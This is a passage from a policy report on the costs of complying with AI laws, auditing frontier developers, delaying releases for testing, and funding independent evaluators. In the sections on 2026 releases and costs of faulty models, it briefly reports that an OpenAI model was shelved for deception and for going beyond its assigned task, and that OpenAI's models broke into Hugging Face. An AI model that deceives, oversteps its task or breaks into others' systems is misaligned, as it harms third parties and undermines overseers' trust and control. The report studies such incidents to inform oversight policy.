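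Higher wages, however, would raise the estimate. Most experts at a workshop held for the 2021 study said that €32 an hour was too low for AI specialists. At twice that wage, the five requirements would cost about €53,000 a year. The study also left out fees for outside lawyers and consultants, which can be large for a company with no compliance staff. The German AI Association (2026) quotes a mid-sized industrial AI company that had invested "enormous resources in personnel and external consultancy" to comply.

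The highest estimate adds up figures from different companies. *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators* (Bonefeld-Dahl, 2026) puts the initial cost for a 50-person company at €320,000 to €600,000, and later costs at up to €150,000 a year. Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl heads the industry group DIGITALEUROPE and was arguing for a delay and lighter treatment of machines and medical devices. Her lower initial figure appears to be the top of the 2021 study's range for a company of that size, €216,000 to €319,000, which already includes the first year's running costs. Her higher figure matches the sum of three figures she cites from the German interviews: €300,000 in yearly costs, €200,000 for certification and €100,000 for staff. No company in that study reported paying all three.

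The lower figure is also for companies without a quality system. Many of the manufacturers she writes about will have one, because they already work under strict product safety rules. For a 50-person company that only has to upgrade its existing system, the 2021 study puts the first-year cost at €159,000 to €202,000.

### How much would the EU's amendments save?

In November 2025 the Commission proposed to simplify the Act, and this time it had an incentive to show large savings for companies. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) estimates that the AI changes would save €297 million to €433 million a year. Between half and three-quarters of that comes from dropping a duty on companies to make sure their staff understand AI, which is unrelated to high-risk systems. The calculation assumes that about 222,750 companies would each have spent €1,000 a year on this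 duty, beyond the training they would have given anyway.

Another €68 million to €204 million comes from postponing the high-risk rules, which became law in July 2026. The Commission had earlier estimated that these rules would cost companies €100 million to €500 million a year, plus about €100 million for verification, provided that official technical standards were ready. Its staff assumed that without standards the costs would be 34% higher:

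*0.34 × (€100 million + €100 million) = €68 million*

*0.34 × (€500 million + €100 million) = €204 million*

This is an avoided increase, so it doesn't make compliance any cheaper once the rules apply.

The 34% comes from a survey of companies that had signed a voluntary pledge on AI. One-fifth of respondents expected costs to rise by more than 80%, about 13% expected a rise of 50% to 80%, and about 27% a rise of 20% to 50%. The remaining 40% gave no figure. The average is 34% only if those who gave no figure are counted as expecting no increase. Excluding them raises the average to about 57%, and the saving would then be €113 million to €340 million. Neither estimate is reliable, because the percentages suggest that only 15 or 30 companies answered the question.

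The 2021 study still shapes even the smallest estimates in the debate. The Commission expects simpler documentation to save €2,000 per system for companies slightly above the usual size limit for small firms. That is a quarter of the roughly €8,000 the study estimated for record-keeping and user information combined. Commission staff multiplied the €2,000 by 1,250 companies to get €2.5 million, but their stated assumptions give only about 520 companies.

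The Commission also proposed letting all small and medium-sized companies use a simplified quality system, and estimated that about 7,000 more companies would qualify. It put no euro value on this change, even though the quality system is the largest upfront cost in the 2021 study. The saving for a small company that has to build such a system could therefore be larger than the official figures.

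The much larger figure often cited in arguments about the Act, €5 billion in savings by 2029, covers the whole package of digital reforms, including changes to rules on cookies, data and cybersecurity reports. The AI measures account for at most about a third of the package's yearly savings for businesses. The German AI Association cites the full figure as a sign of "the genuine scale of the problem".

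Estimates for the whole economy depend heavily on how many systems are high-risk. Renda and colleagues assumed 10%, which gave a cost of €347 million to €726 million in the EU in 2025, excluding conformity assessment. The Commission's 2025 calculations use 5% to 15% of companies that develop AI, and Kilian and colleagues cite 10% to 20%. A 5% share would lower Renda and colleagues' upper figure to €363 million, and a 20% share would raise it to €1.45 billion. The appliedAI Institute, which classified AI systems under the Act in the German study *Risky Business Safe Bets*, asks the EU to revisit its assumption about this share.

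### Compliance for general-purpose models

The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) compares the cost of compliance with the total investment needed to build a general-purpose model. The nonprofit was arguing for stricter rules on these models, so a low estimate helped its case. It tried to guard against bias by choosing assumptions that raised the estimate, such as San Francisco salaries and a developer that fails its first outside evaluation and has to pay for another.

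For a model trained with 10^24 operations, the estimate includes three months of internal evaluations by five extra employees. Three of them earn €200,000 a year and two earn about €425,000, the top salary in an Anthropic job advertisement, so their time costs about €362,500. An outside evaluation adds €101,162, and technical documentation and a quality system add €360,000. For larger models, the internal work takes a third longer with each tenfold increase in training operations, and the outside evaluation also costs more.

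| Training operations | Total investment | Compliance cost | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | €61 million | €0.82 million | 1.34% |
| 10^25 | €234 million | €0.98 million | 0.42% |
| 10^26 | €1,993 million | €1.41 million | 0.07% |

The share falls because investment grows about 33-fold from the top row to the bottom, while compliance costs rise by only about 70%. The investment figures assume that the developer buys all its chips, which it could reuse for other models. The Commission estimates that training at 10^25 operations costs tens of millions of euros. If training cost €30 million, the same compliance bill would be 3.3% of that, which is eight times The Future Society's share but still small.

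The Future Society took its quality-system figure, about €330,000, from the Commission's 2021 work. The figure matches the top of the range in Renda and colleagues' study, so the estimated cost of regulating models like GPT-4 seems to rest partly on a description of a 100-person medical device company. The calculation also adds this amount for every model, although a developer that already had a quality system would pay about €650,000 for its next model at 10^25 operations, not €980,000.

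The Future Society based its calculation on the European Parliament's draft of the law from June 2023. That draft required a quality system and the involvement of independent experts, neither of which the final Act requires for general-purpose models. But the final Act has duties on copyright, serious incidents and security that The Future Society did not price separately. Its figure for internal evaluations also covers only salaries, while long agent tests and trials with human participants can each cost hundreds of thousands of euros (see the previous section). If these added €1 million to the cost of compliance for a model trained with 10^25 operations, compliance would come to about 0.8% of the investment. This assumes that the developer ran the tests only because of the law, but most large developers would run many of them anyway.

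The laws in California and New York mainly require documents and incident reports, so their direct cost is mostly staff time. If four people who each cost $200,000 a year spend three months on a safety framework and the related reports, the work costs $200,000. That is 0.04% of $500 million, the yearly revenue at which California's stricter duties begin. The Illinois law is likely to cost more because it requires a yearly audit.

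### What a deeper audit adds

Audits vary far more in depth than compliance paperwork does. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels to show how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve. The paper argues for more auditing, and some of its co-authors work for organisations that could be paid to do it, such as the certification company UL Solutions.

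At level 1, which the paper calls the peak of current practice, auditors depend heavily on information from the company and can mainly draw conclusions about a particular system. The paper recommends level 1 as the minimum for all frontier AI. At level 2, auditors see more confidential information, rely less on the company's word, and examine risks across the whole company. The paper sets level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. At level 4, auditors could rule out any deception by the company serious enough to change their conclusions.

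If a developer says it tested whether its model could help with biological weapons, a level 1 auditor might read the test report, question the testers and repeat some of the tests. At level 2, the auditor might also look for unreported tests, interview staff who disagreed with the decision to release, and check who could have stolen the model. A level 4 auditor would need proof that the records were genuine and that the tested model was the one the developer uses.

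A deeper audit costs more. Auditors may need to see the model's internal workings, its training process, the company's use of computing power and the minutes of its decisions. The company has to provide this access without leaking secrets, for instance by letting a few auditors read certain documents only on its premises. The audit team needs experts in AI evaluation, safety, security and corporate governance, and one firm may not employ them all.

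Brundage and colleagues also want audits to expire, because a conclusion about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks if the company changes the model or the software around it. They recommend thorough periodic audits, extra reviews after major releases or incidents, and automated monitoring in between. Under this scheme, a company that releases models often would pay for more reviews.

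### From a certificate to a full audit

A management-system certificate is probably the cheapest of these outside checks. The auditor confirms that a company has suitable procedures and follows them, but does not test whether a model is safe. For a company of 100 people, Renda and colleagues estimated that the first audit of a quality system would cost €32,550 to €65,100, or 21 to 42 days of an auditor's time at €1,550 a day. They put the yearly follow-up at about €9,000. An audit against ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems, is similar work and would probably cost a similar amount. The certificate would not be enough to show compliance with the AI Act. As Kilian and colleagues explain, the European standards bodies are writing a separate quality-system standard for that purpose.

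Outside testing of a single IT product for a security certificate costs €25,000 to €35,000 in France and about €40,000 in the Netherlands, according to Renda and colleagues. Evaluating a frontier model takes longer. The Future Society estimates that an outside evaluation costs €101,162 to €410,201, depending on the model's size, which is equivalent to about 250 to 1,000 hours of work at €400 an hour. It based this estimate on interviews and on costs in other regulated industries, because academics and nonprofits did most outside evaluations in 2023 and their costs did not represent market prices.

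The fee for a full audit can be estimated from the time it takes:

*fee = auditors × weeks × hours per week × hourly rate*

The company's staff also have to find documents, arrange access and answer questions. The table assumes one hour of staff time for every hour the auditors work. It values staff time at €200 an hour, roughly the top salary in The Future Society's estimate, and auditors' time at €400 an hour, notified bodies' 2021 rate for reviewing documents. The team sizes and durations are illustrative and do not come from Brundage and colleagues.

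| Audit | Auditors | Weeks | Hours | Audit fee | Company's staff time | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One system, near level 1 | 4 | 4 | 640 | €256,000 | €128,000 | €384,000 |
| Whole company, near level 2 | 10 | 12 | 4,800 | €1.92 million | €0.96 million | €2.88 million |

The real price could be much higher. Few people can audit a frontier developer, and the developers compete to hire them. Auditors may also need computing power for their own tests and insurance against lawsuits over their conclusions.

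If the company had one larger audit each year and a smaller one for each of five major releases, it would pay €4.8 million a year. That is about 1% of revenue for a company that takes in €500 million, and a much smaller share for the largest developers. The White House accord also allows a single yearly audit near level 1, which would cost less than a tenth as much.

Nobody can work out the price of level 3 and 4 audits from hours and rates yet, because the methods still have to be invented. Brundage and colleagues propose that philanthropists, governments and AI companies pay for that research, and that the most advanced developers take part in early trials.

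## What does waiting for test results cost?

For a large developer, waiting a few weeks to release a model can cost far more than the tests themselves. The developer forgoes sales, a rival may release first, and the model loses value as better ones arrive. A developer with revenue like Anthropic's in 2026 could lose about $260 million in sales during a four-week wait. Outside testers have often had much less than four weeks, and competition gives each company a reason to keep testing short. Releasing a faulty model can also be expensive, and in 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic chose to hold work back.

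### What four weeks could cost

A simple estimate needs three numbers:

*lost sales = weeks of delay × weekly revenue × increase from the new model*

In a securities filing, Anthropic reported revenue of $17 billion for the third quarter of 2026, or about $1.3 billion a week. If it had a finished model that would raise revenue by 5%, and it waited four weeks for test results before releasing it, it would forgo 4 × $1.3 billion × 0.05, or about $260 million. That is roughly $9 million a day, about three times the €2.88 million cost of the whole-company audit in the previous section.

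The 5% is an assumption, and the company would lose less in profit than in sales because it would also spend less on computing power to serve customers. If that computing power would have taken half of each extra dollar, the company is $130 million worse off. Some customers will also delay their purchases rather than cancel them. For example, a bank that wants to rewrite an old program may start a month late and pay the same amount. If half the sales are only delayed, the loss falls to $65 million, still roughly 20 times the price of the audit.

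Other omissions make the estimate too low. If a rival releases first and 1% of Anthropic's existing business moves to it for a year, Anthropic loses $680 million in sales. Models also go out of date quickly. Gangwar (2026) reports in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, about a month after GPT-6 Astra. A four-week wait takes 15% of the selling time of a model that stays current for six months, but 80% if a successor is due after five weeks.

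Waiting costs a small company much less. With annual revenue of $100 million and the same 5%, a four-week wait costs about $385,000, close to the price of the smaller audit in the previous section. Waiting is therefore the dominant cost mainly for developers that already have high revenue.

A test costs the developer sales only if it delays a model that is otherwise ready. Developers can avoid much of the delay by giving testers early versions while training continues. But the released version may behave differently from the one the testers saw.

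### How long outside testers have had

Developers rarely publish the full schedule of their own tests, so the best record covers testing by outsiders. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the blogger miclchen, collects the published access periods. Miclchen used an AI model for the research and checked some of the entries by hand. The table separates what developers and testers stated from what miclchen inferred from dates.

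| Model and release date | Time before release | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | OpenAI began recruiting outside experts about 7 months before | Length of access not stated |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | About 2.5 months of red-teaming | Inferred from the start and release dates |
| o1-preview, September 2024 | METR: 6 days | Stated |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR: 7 days | Stated |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR: 3 weeks of work, starting 4 weeks before release | Stated |
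| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | The UK's AISI: 8 days | Stated |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | AISI: 3 working days; US government testers: one week | Stated |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Apollo Research: up to 12 days | Inferred from dates; Apollo says it had less |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio, a biosecurity group: 8 days | Stated |

The seven months in the first row and the eight days in the last can't be compared directly, because they measure different things. The seven months run from when OpenAI started looking for testers, and nobody has published how long each tester had the model. Among the stated periods, METR had only six days in September 2024, and the longest came almost a year later, with GPT-5. The record is also incomplete, because many developers never disclosed how long outsiders had. Some testers told Axios in 2026, however, that they were getting far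 less time than before, in some cases days instead of weeks.

Testers who get a model shortly before its release can run out of time to assess it. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, received its first version of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026, 12 days before release. It expected to need a long time to develop the necessary experiments, and it declined to give a formal assessment.

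The stated periods can overstate the time available for testing. According to Axios, outside researchers often share a single connection to the model, with a usage cap. Suppose a tester wants to make 800 attempts at hacking tasks, each using 10 million tokens, and the connection allows a million tokens a minute. The 8 billion tokens would take about five and a half days of nonstop use. A tester with three days would finish just over half of the attempts and have no time left to study the results.

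The EU's voluntary code of practice says at least 20 business days, or four weeks, of testing is appropriate for most systemic risks and evaluation methods. AEF-1, a 2025 standard for AI evaluations, says the same period is often necessary for substantially new systems. None of the outside testing periods stated in the table is that long, though METR's access to GPT-5 came close. In the example above, extending testing from one week to four would cost the developer another $195 million in sales, unless the testers could start on an earlier version.

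### What OpenAI and Anthropic held back in 2026

The clearest case of a test result stopping a release is GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI confirmed on 28 September it would not release. Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* that the model had shown what the company considered high levels of deception. It was also willing to go beyond its assigned task without checking back. OpenAI had expected the model to be much better at working without human help, according to Gangwar, so the fault lay close to its main selling point. The company released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

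Other delays that year affected training. In August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. In this stage of training, a model learns from rewards for good results. OpenAI also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes these decisions to the July break-in at Hugging Face and to early evidence that Astra might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in OpenAI's safety policy. TechSpot (2026) reported that OpenAI also slowed Astra's release.

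Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on 30 November that the company had postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The main purpose was to improve the model's alignment (how reliably it behaves as intended) and better protect its weights from theft. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him calling the delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If the next model reached customers six weeks late, Anthropic would lose about $390 million in sales under the assumptions above.

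Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve, as Amodei (2026) explains in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. This pause probably affects revenue sooner than the training delay does, because it keeps finished models from most customers. A third measure, a 14-day wait before Anthropic uses a new frontier model to research better ones, restricts the company's own use and need not delay sales.

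The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that favours a much longer international slowdown, estimated that the training delay would set back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. The effect is small partly because Anthropic's research continues during the delay. The group's response, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), adds that the estimate probably understates the effect slightly. The estimate also leaves out Amodei's reason for the delay, which is to make the model better protected and better behaved.

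Waiting before using new models for research appears to slow AI progress more. Lifland estimates that a 14-day wait, if it applied throughout the period when AI speeds up its own development, would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks. Amodei proposes a legal minimum of 60 to 90 days, which would delay full automation by about two months. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) by about four months, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The delay is limited because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

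### Why companies race

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the companies' position as a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in game theory where each side does better by acting selfishly whatever the other does. If both do so, they end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

Suppose companies A and B finish similar models on the same day, and each can test for one week or four. The assumptions are:

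- Each earns $1 billion from its model if both release together and nothing goes wrong.
- A company that releases three weeks before the other takes $200 million of the other's earnings.
- Each short test adds a 10% chance of a serious accident. An accident costs both companies $1 billion each, because customers and governments lose trust in the whole industry. The expected cost of one short test is therefore $100 million to each company.

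The table shows what each company can expect to earn, in millions of dollars.

| | B tests for one week | B tests for four weeks |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests for one week** | A: 800, B: 800 | A: 1,100, B: 700 |
| **A tests for four weeks** | A: 700, B: 1,100 | A: 1,000, B: 1,000 |

If B tests for one week, A earns $800 million by testing for one week and $700 million by testing for four. If B tests for four weeks, A earns $1,100 million by testing for one week and $1,000 million by testing for four. A earns $100 million more from the shorter test in both cases, and B faces the same choice. Both therefore test for one week and earn $800 million each, although each would have earned $1,000 million if both had tested for four.

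If every company must test for at least four weeks, only the bottom right cell of the table remains possible. Each company is then $200 million better off than in the race, so each could sensibly support a rule that it would not follow alone. A fine of more than $100 million for a short test would have the same effect. The rule is weaker if it does not cover some competitors. Amodei says American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, and four weeks would use up 8% to 15% of such a lead. The loss need not grow with each release, since a company can develop its next model while it tests the current one.

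Companies that compete repeatedly could also settle on longer tests without a law. If two companies informally agree to test for four weeks, one that breaks the agreement gains $100 million once. But if the other responds with short tests from then on, the company that broke the agreement loses $200 million on every later release. This works only if each company can see how long the other tested, which is hard, as the gaps in the public record show. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a nonprofit on AI standards, told Fortune (2026) that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions to slow down.

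OpenAI's safety policy takes competition into account. Its *Preparedness Framework* commits the company not to release a model with "High" capability until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. But the 2025 version, which AINews quotes, also says that if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". The clause requires rigorous confirmation first. Even so, if one company shortens its testing, another could use that as a reason to lower its own standards.

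### What a faulty model costs its developer

The race in the example depends on an accident being fairly cheap for the company that causes it. If an accident cost that company $2.5 billion, choosing the short test would have an expected cost of $250 million, more than the $200 million the company could take from its rival. Both companies would then test for four weeks even without a rule.

Suppose a fault would force Anthropic to stop all sales for a week, at a cost of $1.3 billion. The $260 million wait pays for itself if it lowers the chance of such a stoppage by more than 20 percentage points. If the failure cost ten times as much, a reduction of more than two points would be enough.

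The best-documented case of this kind involves a model OpenAI was still testing, so it is only indirect evidence about faulty releases. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI stopped research work that could run code or use tools with internet access, then checked each kind of work before allowing it to resume. A significant number of Astra jobs were still on hold in mid-August. OpenAI says meeting its new security standards brought "great cost and delays" but gives no figure. It estimates that the extra monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. A similar failure in a released product could also lead to refunds, lawsuits and lost customers.

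Caution may also bring commercial benefits. Amodei argues that recruits, and sometimes customers, favour companies with responsible practices, which pushes competitors to copy those practices. He has an interest in saying so, though he also says that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Investors did not seem alarmed by the training delay. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, relays a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news. This is weak evidence, because it covers only one morning and Amodei announced several other things in the same essay.

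A developer that weighs only its own losses will still tend not to wait long enough, because some of the harm falls on others. Hugging Face, for example, had no say in how carefully OpenAI ran its test.

Extra time helps only if the tests can find the fault. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model, built for long tasks, that failed during limited internal use in ways the company's pre-release evaluations had missed. Running those evaluations for another month might still have missed the failures. OpenAI paused access and used the failures to build new evaluations.

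## Who pays for testing?

Developers run and pay for most of the tests they report on their own models. Donations, taxes and fees from developers fund outside evaluators, many of which also rely on free use of the models they test. These sums are growing. The nonprofit METR raised commitments of about $71 million in six months of 2026, and Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Most reform proposals would still make developers pay but stop them from choosing who tests their models.

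### Who runs the tests that developers report

When developers release a new model, they usually publish a system card, which describes the model and its test results. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a preliminary study from 2026, traced every evaluation cited in 75 public system cards to the organisation behind it and to that organisation's funders. Of the 519 evaluations, 68% were internal and about 166 came from outsiders, or roughly two per card.

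The same few outside evaluators appeared in several developers' cards, and some had taken money from developers whose models they helped to evaluate. Brundage and colleagues similarly describe a field with a handful of specialised private evaluators and a few government agencies. A small set of donors, companies and governments funded much of the outside work, and the money was significantly more concentrated than chance would predict. Several evaluators could therefore lose income at the same time if one large funder changes its priorities.

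The study counts evaluations rather than spending, so a quiz that costs $100 to run and a three-week investigation by experts each count once. The developers' share of spending could therefore be well above or below 68%. The study is also limited to tests that developers cited and funders that evaluators disclosed.

### Where the money comes from

Developers seldom publish their testing budgets, but Anthropic has given one large figure, $1 billion. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (Anthropic, 2026) announced that Accenture's evaluators would work inside Anthropic, with access like an employee's, to red-team models, test safeguards and check whether the company keeps its safety commitments. The $1 billion is for building up the capacity to do such work, so it is not the price of a single audit. Spent evenly over five years, it comes to $200 million a year, or about 0.3% of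 Anthropic's revenue at the rate of the third quarter of 2026.

Anthropic pays Accenture directly, although it said in the same announcement that pooled or government funding would be better. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) points out that Accenture is also the largest user of Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code. Such ties could bias an evaluator, and a developer can also stop paying the fees. Stopping is harder when the law requires developers to hire an auditor, as does the Illinois rule quoted in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026).

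Some nonprofits combine fees with donations. Epoch AI, a research group that builds AI benchmarks, has done contract work for OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI. According to its *Funders* page, the group aims to charge at least as much as industry consultants so that its donors don't subsidise its clients.

METR refuses money from AI companies and donations from employees of frontier developers. Its supporters include the Audacious Project (a funding initiative housed at TED), the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences and the UK government's AISI. In August 2026, METR announced $71 million in commitments in its *Updates*. This is almost five times the roughly $15 million it had sought for its main work in 2026, though donors may pay over several years.

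Anthropic now has evaluators from Accenture, whose staff it pays for, and from METR, whose staff are funded by donors. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had also begun to receive employee-like access.

Donations can be large but uneven. Epoch AI's list of large gifts since 2022 totals about $50 million, excluding one grant of undisclosed size. About 96% of that came from one grantmaker, Coefficient Giving, including $22.7 million in October 2026. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI systems under control, had revenue of $10 million in 2023 and $22,060 in 2024, according to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, a newsletter article that cites tax filings. The drop may look worse than it was, because a nonprofit can record a multiyear grant as revenue in the year the donor promises it. Still, Redwood spent $2.9 million in 2024, and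 its assets fell from $12 million to $6.5 million in two years.

Critics also object to where the donations come from. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some evaluators have been attacked for their close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money to where it will do the most good and has funded much work on extreme risks from AI. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) examined the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve organisations that had called for "meaningfully independent" evaluators, and found that many of them shared funders and board members and that some of their leaders had worked for AI companies. An evaluator that takes no money from developers may still depend on people with strong views about AI. The criticism applies to some organisations more than others. METR names a fairly wide range of foundations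 as funders, though it gives no amounts, while Epoch AI depends heavily on one.

METR does accept free use of models. Its inquiry into the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models used about $400,000 of credits from OpenAI, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026). At $5 per million tokens, that would buy 80 billion tokens, twice as many as the largest hacking test priced earlier. The credits cost OpenAI less than $400,000, because it only has to supply the computing power. But an evaluator that cannot pay the full price has to ask the company it is investigating for help, and the company can refuse.

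Governments also pay for testing. The UK AI Security Institute receives £66 million a year, according to its *About* page. It has more than 100 technical staff and is distributing over £15 million in research grants. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has had much less to spend. In 2024, Congress allotted up to $10 million to its predecessor. Some public money also goes to private evaluators such as METR, which earns a small part of its income from a contract to advise the European AI Office.

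### Why the market pays for too little testing

Suppose a thorough evaluation costs $2 million. By catching faults early, it would save the developer $1.5 million and save everyone else $5 million, for example by preventing attacks on other companies' computers. The evaluation is worth $6.5 million in total, but a developer that considers only its own profit won't pay for it, because doing so would lose it $500,000.

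Developers do a good deal of testing, because accidents hurt them too and some laws require it. Others who benefit could pay for more, but each does best by waiting for someone else to pay, because anyone can read an evaluator's results once it publishes them. Economists call this free-riding. An evaluator could sell its results to subscribers instead, but then everyone else would remain uninformed.

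Outsiders who want to test models themselves often can't afford to. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* estimates that running six models three times each on PaperBench, a test in which agents reproduce research papers, would cost more than $150,000. University groups, journalists and even government institutes now run out of money before they reach technical limits.

Testers spend some of their limited money on the duplicated runs mentioned earlier. If a developer and three outside groups each pay $9,500 to run the same model on PaperBench, they spend $38,000 in total. If the developer shared its full records, the other three could spend their combined $28,500 on new tests. The EvalEval Coalition argues that if two groups used each expensive run, the field would save more than it could with every method of shortening tests combined.

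*Every Eval Ever* (2026) describes the common format and public collection of results that the coalition has built. According to IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation*, each record covers who produced the result and how, which model they tested, what settings they used, and how to read the score. Testers can also include the model's answer to every question. A tool converts records from common testing software into the format, which reduces the work of sharing for testers, since other people get most of the benefit.

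Evaluation Cards' *A reporting layer over evaluation infrastructure*, a catalogue of published scores, finds that 78% of results leave out at least one part of the test's set-up, so nobody else can repeat the test exactly. The most common omissions are the limit on the length of the model's answers and the settings that control how it selects words.

Sharing cannot remove all duplicated testing, and some duplication is useful. An auditor who repeats part of a test can check the developer's records instead of trusting that they are complete. Evaluators also have good reason to keep some material secret. A public record of a biology test might help someone make a weapon, and a developer could train its next model on published answers.

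### Other ways to pay

Four arrangements could replace or supplement today's mix of funding. Developers pay in three of them and may recover some of the cost by raising prices.

| Arrangement | Who bears the cost in the end | How stable is the money? | What would an opponent object? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory levy on developers | Developers' owners and customers | Fairly stable, but it moves with sales or investment | Careful and careless developers pay at the same rate |
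| Voluntary pooled fund | Owners and customers of the companies that join | Weak, because members can leave | Large contributors may influence the fund |
| Public testing, free to developers | Taxpayers | Depends on each government's budget | The public pays a bill for some of the world's richest companies |
| Fee per model, set by a regulator | Owners and customers of the developer that releases the model | Moves with the number of releases, unless there is also a yearly charge | The regulator comes to depend on the industry |

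*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) offers the most detailed plan for a pooled fund. Companies might contribute 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI. For companies that invest $19 billion to $100 billion, that is roughly $10 million to $50 million each, which Koivula and Tlaie compare to the average audit fee of a large American company. The fund, run by an independent nonprofit, would choose and pay the assessors and rotate them so that none worked with the same developer for too long. *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026), from the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, proposes a clearinghouse that would accredit evaluators as well as fund them.

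A voluntary fund has its own free-rider problem. If six companies each pay $30 million a year, the fund has $180 million, enough for dozens of the whole-company audits priced earlier at €2.88 million. A company that leaves saves $30 million a year, and the fund still has $150 million to spend on improving trust in the whole industry, including the company that left. Every member therefore has a reason to leave, unless customers, insurers or the law require an assessment from the fund.

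American stockbrokers must belong to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that charges them fees and supervises them, to do business with the public. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that leaders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have discussed a standards body that would test advanced models before release. In July, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had proposed one similar to FINRA. If membership were compulsory, the body's fees would work much like a levy.

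How much each company pays under a levy depends on what the government bases it on. A levy of 0.05% of revenue would cost Anthropic about $34 million a year at its third-quarter revenue rate, and a company with revenue of $100 million would pay $50,000. Small companies would pay little, but so would a developer that gives its models away, even if those models are expensive to test.

Publicly funded testing doesn't require collecting money from developers, and it lets a government test models that no company would pay to have examined. It also lets countries free-ride on each other, since British taxpayers pay for tests of American models that people use all over the world. In the United States, *Fund and facilitate growth of the accountability ecosystem*, from the Commerce Department's NTIA, favours more federal support for independent auditing and red-teaming, including grants, data and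 computing power. NTIA also wants the government to be able to run evaluations itself. Money may not be enough, however. Anthropic told the agency that people with red-teaming skills worked mainly in private AI companies, so a government that wants more testing may first have to train testers or hire them away.

Different organizations can pay for different tests. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* (Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, 2025) gives nine criteria for deciding whether a government, its contractors, grant-funded outsiders or the AI companies should build a particular test. For example, a government is probably the best choice to build a test that requires secret knowledge of weapons, while a developer can cheaply build one for routine faults in its own product.

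### How drug-review fees work

Since 1992, the Prescription Drug User Fee Act has let the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) charge drug companies for reviewing new medicines and spend the money on more staff. Before then, taxpayers paid for the reviews, and companies often waited years for a decision because the FDA had too few reviewers. In return for the fees, the agency accepted target times, which are now ten months for a standard review and six for a priority one.

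In the fiscal year that ended in September 2026, a drug company paid the FDA about $4.7 million to submit an application with clinical data, plus about $442,000 a year for each product already on the market. The company owes the fee whether or not the FDA approves the drug, and it can't choose its reviewers. Both rules weaken the link between payment and result that is a concern when an AI developer hires its own auditor.

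Suppose a government wanted to fund an AI testing agency with AISI's budget of £66 million in the same way. If developers released 30 covered models a year, the agency could charge £2.2 million for each. But if releases fell to 15, its income would halve and it would still have to pay its staff. The drug programme reduces this problem by raising only 20% of its fee income from applications and 80% from yearly charges. With the same split, the AI agency would charge £440,000 for each new model and, if 60 models were on the market, £880,000 a year for each of those. A fall from 30 releases to 15 would then reduce its income by £6.6 million, or 10%.

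Drug companies accepted the fees largely because they wanted faster decisions, and large AI developers might do the same. In the earlier example of a four-week wait, a developer with Anthropic's revenue lost between $2.3 million and $9 million a day, depending on how many sales it postponed rather than lost and how much it saved on computing. A fee of £2.2 million (about $3 million) would pay for itself if it brought the results forward by two days. A company with revenue of $100 million loses only about $14,000 a day, so it would never recover the fee that way. The drug programme lets small companies in this position apply for a waiver of the fee for their first application.

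The fees drug companies pay now cover most of the cost of drug review, but the FDA may collect them only if Congress keeps its own contribution above a set minimum. Congress has to renew the fees every five years, and before each renewal the FDA negotiates its targets with the industry. Critics argue that these negotiations give companies too much influence over their regulator, and that deadlines push reviewers to hurry.

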